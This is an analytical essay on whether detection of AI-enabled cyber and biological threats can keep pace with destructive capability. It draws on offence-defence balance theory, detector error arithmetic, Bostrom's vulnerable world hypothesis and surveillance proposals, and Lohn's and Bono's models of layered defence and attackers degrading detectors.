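# Can detection of AI-enabled threats keep pace with destructive capabilities?

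## What does it mean for detection to keep pace?

In security and public health, detection means noticing a threat early enough for someone to prevent or limit the harm. An AI-enabled threat is a planned or actual harm that AI makes easier, faster, cheaper or larger, such as a break-in to a hospital's computers or an attempt to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. Companies, public-health agencies, police forces and AI developers all detect threats, and most of them did so in some form long before AI mattered.

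The dispute is over whether detection can keep up. AI may raise the destructive capability of many people at once. Destructive capability here means the harm that an actor with given skill, money and tools could cause. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that AI systems can reduce the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons, allowing more actors to cause harm. It also says that many of the abilities useful in a cyberattack strengthen defence, since a defender can use the same tool to find a software flaw and repair it first. The report leaves open which side gains more.

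People often treat this question as one about the offence-defence balance, an older idea that compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The idea comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the same example in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), but argue that a balance exists only for a particular objective and a particular set of actors. The ratio for a gang extorting a school may therefore differ from the ratio for a state spying on a bank. The ratio can also shift as both sides spend more.

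Detection is only one part of defence. A firm with very sound software may cost little to defend even if it detects almost no intrusions, while a hospital that detects every intrusion may still lose its records. Evidence that the balance favours defence is therefore only weak evidence that detection is keeping pace, and vice versa.

### Four points at which a defender can notice a threat

The earliest thing to detect is a person's intent. For example, someone might tell a chatbot that he wants to shut down a hospital's computers, or tell an online group that he wants to infect a crowd. Detecting intent requires watching people, because it shows only in what they say and do.

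In the next stage, preparation, a cyberattacker probes a company's servers to learn what software they run (reconnaissance), and a would-be poisoner buys laboratory equipment or asks an AI service a series of questions about a pathogen. Detecting purchases and queries usually means watching people, since both can be traced to an account or a name, whereas probing can be detected on the target's own machines. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for monitoring preparation without guessing at motives. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. According to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), analysts plan this work by listing the technically plausible routes to bomb material, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. This approach works well for plutonium, which has few owners, but less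 well for laptops and incubators, which have many.

Defenders can also detect an attack already under way, as when an intruder moves between machines on a network or an air sampler in a railway station picks up a pathogen that someone has released. At this stage they mainly monitor equipment and places, but this involves some monitoring of people too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts it as a defensive advantage that organisations can log nearly everything on their own networks, including what their users do.

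The last signs to appear are the first effects of an attack, such as files that staff can no longer open or a cluster of patients with an unexpected illness. Noticing these does not require a suspect, though disease surveillance uses patients' records.

At each later stage in this sequence, the defender has less need to watch individuals but also less time. Much of the argument over AI and detection is about which stages defenders should spend their effort on.

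### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cases, such as user accounts, network connections or equipment orders, and ten are real threats. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless cases | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cases, 10 of which are real threats, and flags 9 of the threats and 99 of the 990 harmless cases. Its sensitivity, the share of real threats it flags, is 90%. Its miss rate, the share of real threats it fails to flag, is the remaining 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is also 10%. The base rate, the share of all examined cases that are real threats, is 1%. The detector's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is 9 of 108, or about 8%.

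In the table, only one alarm in twelve is genuine, though people often take "90% sensitive" to mean that nine in ten are. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were real threats, the same detector would flag 90 real and 90 harmless cases, and precision would be 50%. People who plan mass harm are far rarer than one in a hundred.

Defenders can usually catch more threats by flagging activity more readily, but this also produces more false positives. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that if AI makes false alarms less onerous to inspect, defenders can set more aggressive thresholds. Sorting nine real alerts from ninety-nine false ones is a serious burden for one analyst but perhaps trivial for software, provided that the software can tell them apart.

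### The test of time

There are two tests for whether detection keeps pace. The first measures time from a threat's first visible sign, meaning the earliest trace that a defender could in principle observe. Detection keeps pace by this test if the time to detection stays shorter than the time to harm.

Nuclear inspectors already work to a rule of this kind. Detection time should roughly match "conversion time," the time a state would need to turn a material into metal parts for a bomb, according to the IAEA text that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group, reproduces. The IAEA estimates conversion time at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has built and tested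 everything else beforehand.

A detector can therefore fail without getting any worse. If AI lets an attacker finish in two days what used to take two weeks, a monitoring team that needs five days will now be too late. Concealment has a similar effect because it delays the first visible sign, leaving less time before the harm. As Bengio and colleagues note, an attacker can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, entirely offline. The developer then sees nothing, and the first visible sign may not appear until the attacker interacts with the target.

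Detection before harm must also leave someone enough time to act. The security writer Winn Schwartau, who introduced what he calls time-based security in 1999, expresses this condition as P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect and R is the time to respond. In his example of a jewellery shop, the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, so the window would have to withstand more than 121 seconds of hammering. Ordinary glass would break almost immediately, and even an instant alarm would reduce the required time only to 120 seconds.

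The little data available on old computer breaches looks bad by this standard. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) searched a public database of incidents up to 2016 and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only five entries also recorded how long it took for data to leave the victim's systems. In the four with a comparable discovery time, the data left before the breach was discovered. In one case, the data left after two days and discovery took 15 days. In another, the data left after two months and discovery took a year. Five cases are far too few for a rate, and Farhang and Grossklags call the comparison very preliminary. The incidents also predate current AI, so they provide a baseline but no evidence about the trend.

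The harm from an epidemic grows over time rather than falling on a single date, so detection should come while an outbreak is still small. Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* offers a standard for natural outbreaks that also works here. The standard is to detect an outbreak within seven days of the first case, notify the public-health authorities within one more day, and complete the early response within seven days of notification (Global Health NOW, 2026). In a review of 41 events described in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response. Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, emerged on 5 August, and health workers detected it on 17 September, according to a presentation by Lamorde (2023). Detection therefore took 43 days (the slide lists 46), against a target of seven.

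### The test of numbers

A detector can catch most attacks in time and still let through more each year. By a second test, therefore, detection keeps pace if the miss rate falls at least as fast as the number of capable attackers grows. Capable attackers are those with both the will and the means to attack, and AI plainly affects the means.

The number of attackers who get through is the number who try multiplied by the detector's miss rate. Suppose 100 capable attackers each try once in a year and the detector misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. The next year there are 200 attackers and the miss rate falls to 8%, so 16 get through. The year after, there are 400 attackers and the miss rate falls to 6%, so 24 get through. Sensitivity has risen from 90% to 92% to 94%, and anyone reporting on the detector alone could describe steady progress. To hold the number getting through at 10, the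 miss rate would have had to halve each year, to 5% and then 2.5%.

For some harms, a single successful attack would be a disaster, so what matters is the chance that at least one attacker gets through. If N attackers try independently and the detector misses each with probability m, that chance is 1 − (1 − m)^N. With 100 attackers and a miss rate of 1%, it is about 63%. Doubling the number of attackers raises it to 87%, and also halving the miss rate brings it back to 63%. This is the simplest case of a model in Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers*, where an attacker must get past several defences in a row.

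The same paper relates the time an intruder needs to the chance of going undetected. Suppose defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ, and an intruder needs a time τ to get past one defence. The chance of passing unseen is then e^(−λτ). If the average time to discovery equals τ, then λτ is 1 and 37% of intruders pass unseen. If AI halves τ but λ stays the same, 61% pass. If both sides double their speed, the figure stays at 37%, but each attacker has time for twice as many attempts. Lohn adds in his other 2025 paper that a higher rate of attacks can mean more successful ones in a given period, even if AI speeds up defenders more than attackers in every encounter.

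Plain multiplication may be too pessimistic. It assumes that attempts are independent, but those in today's mass attacks mostly are not. A defence that stops one copy of a computer worm usually stops the rest, so the copies count as roughly one attempt. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different. Attackers who try more often also expose themselves more often, and each discovery can help defenders trace the source, disrupt it and warn other potential victims. How much this offsets the larger number of attempts depends on whether defenders use what they learn from each discovery.

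The test of numbers also has a practical weakness. A missed threat may leave no record, so nobody can calculate the miss rate from a list of known attacks. If the true number of attacks stays at 100 a year and sensitivity improves from 50% to 75%, the recorded number rises from 50 to 75, which looks like an increase in attacks. Bengio and colleagues caution that the observed increase in cyberattacks could reflect help from AI or improved detection.

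### Alerts that nobody can answer

In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. His announcement made the hijacking easy to detect. But according to Farhang and Grossklags, the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because the plane landed at 6:02 and the force did not operate before 8am on weekdays.

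Slow response after a valid alert is also common in more ordinary settings. In a 2025 whooping cough outbreak in Vanuatu's Tafea province, detection took 26 days, notification took one, and the key early response actions took another 24, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*. Better detection would have removed at most about half of those 51 days.

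In computer security, the response to a detected flaw is often to install an update. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that debates about AI and the offence-defence balance assume defenders will invest and adapt, while many organisations do neither. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. AI may well find a flaw and write the repair sooner than any human team. But a business that installs updates months late gains very little from the earlier warning, and an attacker with the same tools can use those months to exploit the flaw.

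## Why might destructive capability outrun detection?

The best-known argument that detection could fall behind starts with a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) about what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

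Szilard would have had no good options. He would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to keep quiet, and explaining it would have spread the secret. A government could have closed its physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating glass and batteries would have left plenty in circulation. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

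Nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never putting them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

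### From easy weapons to preventive policing

Bostrom defines destruction as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He expects this only if society stays in its current state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 of today's roughly 8 billion people, but he cites no count or survey for this figure.

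A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to cause mass destruction would very probably devastate civilisation. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. His paper also covers accidents and harmful incentives facing states or whole populations, but monitoring individuals matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities.

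Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Preventive policing means finding and stopping people before they commit a harmful act.

He doubts that restricting technology would help much. A general halt would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. He favours avoiding especially dangerous research and developing protective technology sooner, but this mostly just delays the danger if the weapon is much easier to develop than the defence.

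Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much, because some weapons would need only one willing user. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to use such weapons, might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one user or thousands, and halving the number of willing users helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Halving is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning six orders of magnitude, halving removes about 5% of the risk. If the scale spans three, it removes about 10%. Bostrom makes an exception for the period when only specialists in certain laboratories can use a new technology, because screening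 those specialists could help a good deal.

The remaining options are policing for individuals and governance for states. Bostrom thinks some Type-1 cases would need both, since a worldwide pandemic could start in a single country without adequate monitoring. Deterrence would not be enough, because some of these attackers do not care about being caught.

### The freedom tag

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a "freedom tag," fitted with cameras and microphones, around the neck. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings. If the software finds something suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them.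 Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional.

The tag would mainly detect preparation, since it would record what people do with their hands and equipment. AI companies cannot see how someone uses an open-weight model offline, but the tag's camera, worn around the user's neck, could record the screen.

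Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its current cost. He thinks savings from reduced crime could exceed the cost. Much would depend on the number of false positives, for which he gives no figure. If each tag raised one false alarm a year, the officers would have to review about 22 million a day.

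He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, a precision of about 1%. He does not recommend this policy.

Bostrom concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even a system kept on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." But he doubts that governments could safely wait until a threat appears, because building the system would take many years and a dangerous method might spread within hours or days of its discovery. He raises the possibility of building the capacity early, using little of it, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could operate it.

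### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that other considerations could outweigh it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some critics wrongly attribute to him the view that even a small chance of a black ball requires constant surveillance of everyone.

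In his harshest passage, Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. But he is discussing a technology with which a single malicious act could kill billions, and he allows for any other mechanism that would prevent misuse as reliably. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* is a critical reply to Bostrom but defends him on this point, noting that his measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the threat. For now, Bostrom suggests narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

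The misreading is still understandable. Bostrom writes in his paper's policy summary that a general capacity to handle such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance," which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention exists. He also says almost nothing about the case against surveillance, on the grounds that readers already know it.

### The arithmetic of capable people

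Bostrom gives no formula, but arithmetic shows why he calls for such reliable policing. Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe and one in a million of them tries each year, for an average of one attempt a year. Suppose also that the police stop every attempt the detector flags and that all other attempts succeed. If the detector flags 99% of attempts, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1%.

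If ten million people are able to attempt an attack and the same share of them try, there will be an average of ten attempts a year. The same detector would then leave a yearly risk of about 9.5% that at least one succeeds. To bring that risk back to 1%, the detector must catch 99.9% of attempts. With an average of A attempts a year instead of a fixed number, the earlier formula for the probability of at least one success becomes 1 − e^(−Am), where m is the miss rate.

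| People able to cause a catastrophe | Average attempts a year | Yearly risk if 99% are stopped | Share to stop for a 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 100 | 63% | 99.99% |

Raising a detector's success rate from 99% to 99.9% means catching nine of every ten threats it used to miss, and those are presumably the hardest to see. Even a small yearly risk accumulates. A constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year gives about a 63% chance of at least one in a century. At 9.5% a year, the chance reaches that level in ten years.

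The table's inputs are invented. Its one-in-a-million rate is the share of people who try to cause a catastrophe in a given year, whereas Bostrom's figure is the share who belong to the apocalyptic residual. If everyone on Earth became able to cause a catastrophe and 8,000 people each tried once, keeping the total risk at 1% would require a miss rate of about one in 800,000, far lower than any existing form of policing achieves.

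By this arithmetic, changing motives also looks more useful than Bostrom suggests. When very few attempts succeed, halving the number of people who try roughly halves the risk. His figure of 5% or 10% applies to a world where policing stops hardly anyone, so half of a large number of attackers may still be far too many. Reducing the number of would-be attackers therefore becomes more valuable as policing improves.

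### Separating skill from motive

Newly capable people could well be more dangerous than those who were capable before, though the table assumes they are no more likely to attack. Until now, the ability to cause mass harm has usually required years of training, and people who complete that training tend to have careers and colleagues to lose. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could put biological and cyber weapons within reach of small groups and individuals. He argues that AI could break the link between ability and motive that has kept most people with destructive wishes from acting on them. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he says that most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI.

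In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, one in a million wants to cause mass harm, and a million people have the skill to do it. If the wish is ten times rarer among the skilled than in the whole population, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI then gives everyone the skill, that number rises to about 100. This is a thousandfold increase in dangerous people from a hundredfold increase in capable ones.

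The evidence for a gap between skill and motive is not clear enough to support the argument. Amodei himself notes evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. This may only reflect who was able to act, since if attacks require skill, successful attackers will be skilled even if most people who want to attack are not. A better test would include people who planned attacks and gave up or failed. It is also uncertain how much AI would help a disturbed and disorganised person, who might lack patience and money as well as knowledge. Such a person may also be careless and so easier to detect. If so, the miss rate would be lower for new attackers than for experts, which would partly offset the increase in the number of attackers.

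Legal scholars Wittes and Blum (2015) made a political version of the argument before today's AI existed. In *The Future of Violence*, they argue that states no longer have a monopoly on the ability to harm large numbers of people, and that governments unable to protect their citizens will lose legitimacy. In a Lawfare post of the same name, they explain that liberal political theory rests on a bargain in which people give up some liberty to a state that can protect them, and this protection makes the rest of their liberty meaningful. The bargain fails if the state cannot protect them, and many smaller attacks might be enough to cause this without any weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Wittes and Blum therefore accept that safeguarding liberty may require strong surveillance and regulation.

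### How many people would try?

Critics of Bostrom object that very few people want a global catastrophe. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and perhaps less competent. Bostrom partly agrees, noting that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than already take part in malicious hacking, which ordinary greed or curiosity can motivate.

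This objection, if correct, makes the risk much smaller. If one capable person in 100 million tried each year, instead of one in a million, ten million capable people would make one attempt a decade on average, and a detector that caught 99% would leave a yearly risk of about 0.1%. But the miss rate would still have to fall as the number of capable people grew. The objection also offers little reassurance about a weapon that a single person could use to kill billions.

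Attempts also often fail without anyone stopping them. If only one in ten undetected attempts would work, the 9.5% in the table falls to about 1%. Some people have wanted to cause enormous harm, but none has yet caused a global catastrophe. Either such harm is harder to cause than it looks, the people who want it are not very capable, or existing precautions work better than they appear to. AI could make such harm easier and these people more capable by supplying missing expertise, so the past may be a poor guide to the future.

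Ćirković adds that the number of people with apocalyptic motives is not fixed. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, so expanded surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If a monitoring system halved the share of attackers it missed but doubled the number of people who tried, just as many attackers would get through. Ćirković supports the idea with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but offers no data on how many attackers surveillance might create.

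The size of any such effect presumably depends on how a government watches people. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance." It would come with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers no design and suspects there are other solutions.

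### Is there a black ball at all?

The vulnerable world hypothesis may be false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis," which holds that, even under present institutions, it is extremely unlikely that any set of technologies would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. He also doubts that anyone could test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Inventing a cheap weapon that destroyed humanity would refute the friendly view, but even this would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

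No easy way to destroy the world has turned up by accident in billions of years, but that history gives limited comfort. Nielsen argues that chance explores only a tiny part of what is physically possible, while someone who understands the subject can search in the right place. He illustrates this with an imagined planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, yet once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done detailed calculations for this example, and it is not evidence of how likely such a surprise is on Earth.

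Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats invention as too random. He proposes looking for catastrophic technologies before anyone invents them, using a map of which possible technologies lead to which and where the dangers lie. He acknowledges that critics may find the task too complex, but replies that they bear the burden of proving it impossible. This reply is weak because he has not shown that anyone can make a useful map. A good map might also help attackers. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can spread dangerous information. Nielsen gives an example in which a nuclear weapons designer mentioned a very simple bomb design in an interview without revealing it, and a physicist who read the interview then worked it out.

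### Defences improve too

Defensive technology is perhaps the most practical reason to doubt that mass surveillance would be necessary. Good vaccines, masks and treatments could make a dangerous pathogen survivable even if nobody detected the person who released it. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials and firefighters. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. His Type-1 category covers only technologies for which ordinary defences fail, so the disagreement is about whether AI will produce such a technology and how long the world would remain exposed to it.

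Faster progress in all fields is safer only if research causes most of the delay between a weapon and its antidote. Some critics conclude that it is safer because it shortens that delay, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach people almost everywhere. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, someone would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

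## Can layered detection hold when attacks multiply?

The arithmetic of capable people treats detection as a single test, so if there are a hundred times as many attackers, the detector's miss rate must fall to a hundredth to keep the number missed the same. Most defenders use several tests. Someone breaking into a company's network may have to get past a password check, a firewall, antivirus software and a program that looks for unusual behaviour, and each gives the defender another chance to notice. If each detector misses 10% of attackers and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attackers get past two detectors and one in a million get past six.

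In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses this multiplication to make a formal case for optimism. He models what would happen if AI agents launched vast numbers of attacks, each different from the last. He concludes that a few more layers of defence, or slightly better ones, can offset an exponential increase in attacks. He presents his models as a starting point for debate and leaves open whether AI will favour attackers overall.

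### The delay model

In what Lohn calls a delay strategy, no layer has to stop the attacker. Each one only holds him up while the defender looks for him. As before, λ is the rate at which the defender discovers intruders and τ is the time one layer takes, so an attacker passes that layer unseen with probability e^(−λτ). He has to escape notice at every layer, so for n layers the probabilities multiply:

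P(one attacker passes every layer undetected) = e^(−λτ) × e^(−λτ) × … = e^(−λτn)

With N independent attacks, the chance of at least one breach follows from the earlier formula, with this probability as the miss rate:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

When this risk is small, it is close to N × e^(−λτn). It therefore grows in proportion to the number of attacks and falls exponentially with the number of layers. The product λτ is the time an attacker needs for one layer, divided by the average time the defender needs to find him.

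| Independent attacks | λτ | Layers | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 20 | 87% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 27 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 40 | 0.2% |

In the first row, each attacker has about one chance in 485 million of passing all 20 layers. A thousand times as many attacks would make a breach likely, but seven more layers would restore the original risk. A thousandfold speed-up on both sides would only let each attacker make a thousand times as many attacks, so the same seven layers would offset it.

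A change in relative speed is much more dangerous. If attackers become twice as fast and detection does not, about 45 of the million get through, and the defender needs 20 more layers to recover. Even cutting the time attackers take to pass each layer by a quarter raises the risk from 0.2% to 26%.

Lohn thinks it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Attackers already automate their scans of networks, stolen files travel no faster than the connection allows, and deceptive emails work only once someone reads them. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can lengthen τ by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins. These measures reduce productivity, as does every extra layer, so a company may find 40 layers unworkable even if it can afford them.

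### Attackers who learn

An attacker may also learn from his failures. In a second model, Lohn assumes that an attacker who has found a way past a layer can keep getting past it until the defender catches him. He can then work through the layers one at a time, but every attempt risks exposing him.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of being detected. Breaking a layer takes 20 attempts on average. The formula counts the 19 failures before the average success, or 285 across all the layers. An attacker escapes detection in all 285 with probability 0.95^285, about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds is about 4.4%.

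Doubling the number of layers, the attempts each layer takes or the detection rate would cut this risk to around one in 100 million. Halving the detection rate would make a breach practically certain. Lohn gives a rule of thumb for when such a defence is viable:

nd/p − ln(N) > 1

Here d is the chance that the defender detects an attempt, p is the chance that an attempt breaks a layer, and N is the number of attackers. He adds that the left side usually has to be well above one for the risk to be acceptable. In his example, the left side is 15 − 11.5, or 3.5.

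### When the layers fail to multiply

Both examples assume that every attacker takes the average time or the average number of attempts. Real attackers would vary, and the lucky ones would expose themselves less. In the learning example, each attempt is as likely to break the layer as to reveal the attacker, so an attacker has a roughly even chance of breaking a layer before the defender notices him. About four or five of the 100,000 attackers should therefore get past all 15 layers, which raises the risk of at least one breach from 4.4% to about 99%. In the delay model, if the time per layer varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with mean τ, the 0.2% in the table's first row becomes 61%.

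Lohn's main argument still holds after these corrections, because risk still falls exponentially as layers increase. It would take 22 layers instead of 15 to bring the learning example back below 5%, and 29 instead of 20 to return to 0.2%. But his figures are too favourable to defenders, so they are a poor basis for deciding how many layers are enough.

A larger problem is that layers often fail together. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) represents this with a factor f, which multiplies the chance that each further layer fails once the earlier ones have failed. In the 20-layer example, an attacker has a 37% chance of passing each layer, and the risk of a breach is 0.2% if the layers are independent (f = 1). If getting past the earlier layers raises the chance of passing the next one to 44% (f = 1.2), the risk grows to about 6%. If it raises the chance to 55% (f = 1.5), the risk is about 99%.

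Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, is an extreme case of having few layers of defence. As Lohn explains in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, it let attackers read other people's private information because websites often keep many users' data on the same servers, with few further defences to pass. AI detectors may create a similar weakness. Lohn warns that AI systems can often be manipulated in the same ways, so an input that fools one might fool several. Twenty detectors built on the same AI model could therefore provide much less protection than 20 independent layers.

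Similarity among attackers helps defenders, and in the 2019 paper its effect is stronger than that of similarity among defences. But this helps little if AI makes attacks more varied.

The delay formula also assumes that an attack ends as soon as the defender detects it. If removing an intruder takes as long as the intruder needs to pass five layers, detection in the last five comes too late. The defender effectively has 15 layers, and the risk rises from 0.2% to 26%. If attackers double their speed and the response time stays the same, detection in the last ten layers comes too late.

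After detecting a learning attacker, the defender must also repair the layers the attacker broke. Lohn assumes that the defender's records show every broken layer and that someone fixes them all, for example by resetting passwords and installing updates. The average attacker makes 20 attempts before detection, about enough to break one layer. If nobody repaired that layer, he would start his next campaign with 14 layers left, and by his sixth he might have only ten. With 100,000 attackers at that stage, Lohn's formula gives a breach risk above 99%. However, the model leaves out that a fix made after one attack can also stop other attackers who rely on the same flaw.

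Large technology companies may come close to meeting these assumptions. Murphy and Stone doubt that the organisations they call "trailing-edge" can, because many run old software and have too few security staff. In the UK survey they cite, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff cybersecurity training in the past year. A formula that shows the benefit of adding layers is of little use to a business that lacks the basic ones.

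A low risk of breach is reassuring only if the defender can survive one. If a million attacks arrive every day, a 0.2% daily risk of breach becomes about 53% over a year. A thousand similar organisations, each facing a million attacks, should expect about two breaches between them. Many organisations could accept such odds for cyberattacks, because secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots can limit the damage, but the same odds would be unacceptable for a pathogen that might kill billions after one release.

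### When attackers degrade the detectors

Lohn's calculations mostly hold the quality of detection fixed while attackers multiply. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models a contest in which attackers also use AI to make detection worse. They might disguise their activity from a good detector, or trigger so many alerts that the defender cannot sort them. The "adversarial discount" is the share of the defensive AI's effectiveness that the defender loses to these tactics.

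Bono writes the chance of a breach as:

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

In this formula, q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, and h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack. On the defender's side, d is the amount of AI deployed, s is the breadth of the signals it can use, and δ is how effective it remains against the attacker's AI. If q₀ is 10% and δds is 9, the defender's AI cuts the risk to 1.1%. If the attacker's AI then doubles h, the risk rises to 2.2%, and if it also halves δ, to 3.9%. When defenders deploy more AI, attackers have more to undermine, so investing in defense can, up to a point, make offensive AI more worthwhile.

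Defenders could use AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before attackers do. Bono expects this to reduce the discount but not eliminate it, because an attacker can use a weakness at once, while a defender has to repair it without breaking a working system.

Bono's main result is about sharing evidence between the "surfaces" a company's security team watches, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If the team's capacity is fixed and it treats each surface separately, every new one leaves less attention for the rest. If a warning from one surface helps detection on all the others, the team recovers some or all of what it lost. He measures this help with γ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full sharing).

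He then compares how much the first unit of AI investment on each side changes the risk. A ratio above 1 means the attacker's unit has the larger effect. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a company with a single surface. With ten surfaces, it rises to 5 if there is no sharing and to about 0.9 if γ is 0.5. With full sharing, it stays at 0.5 however many surfaces there are.

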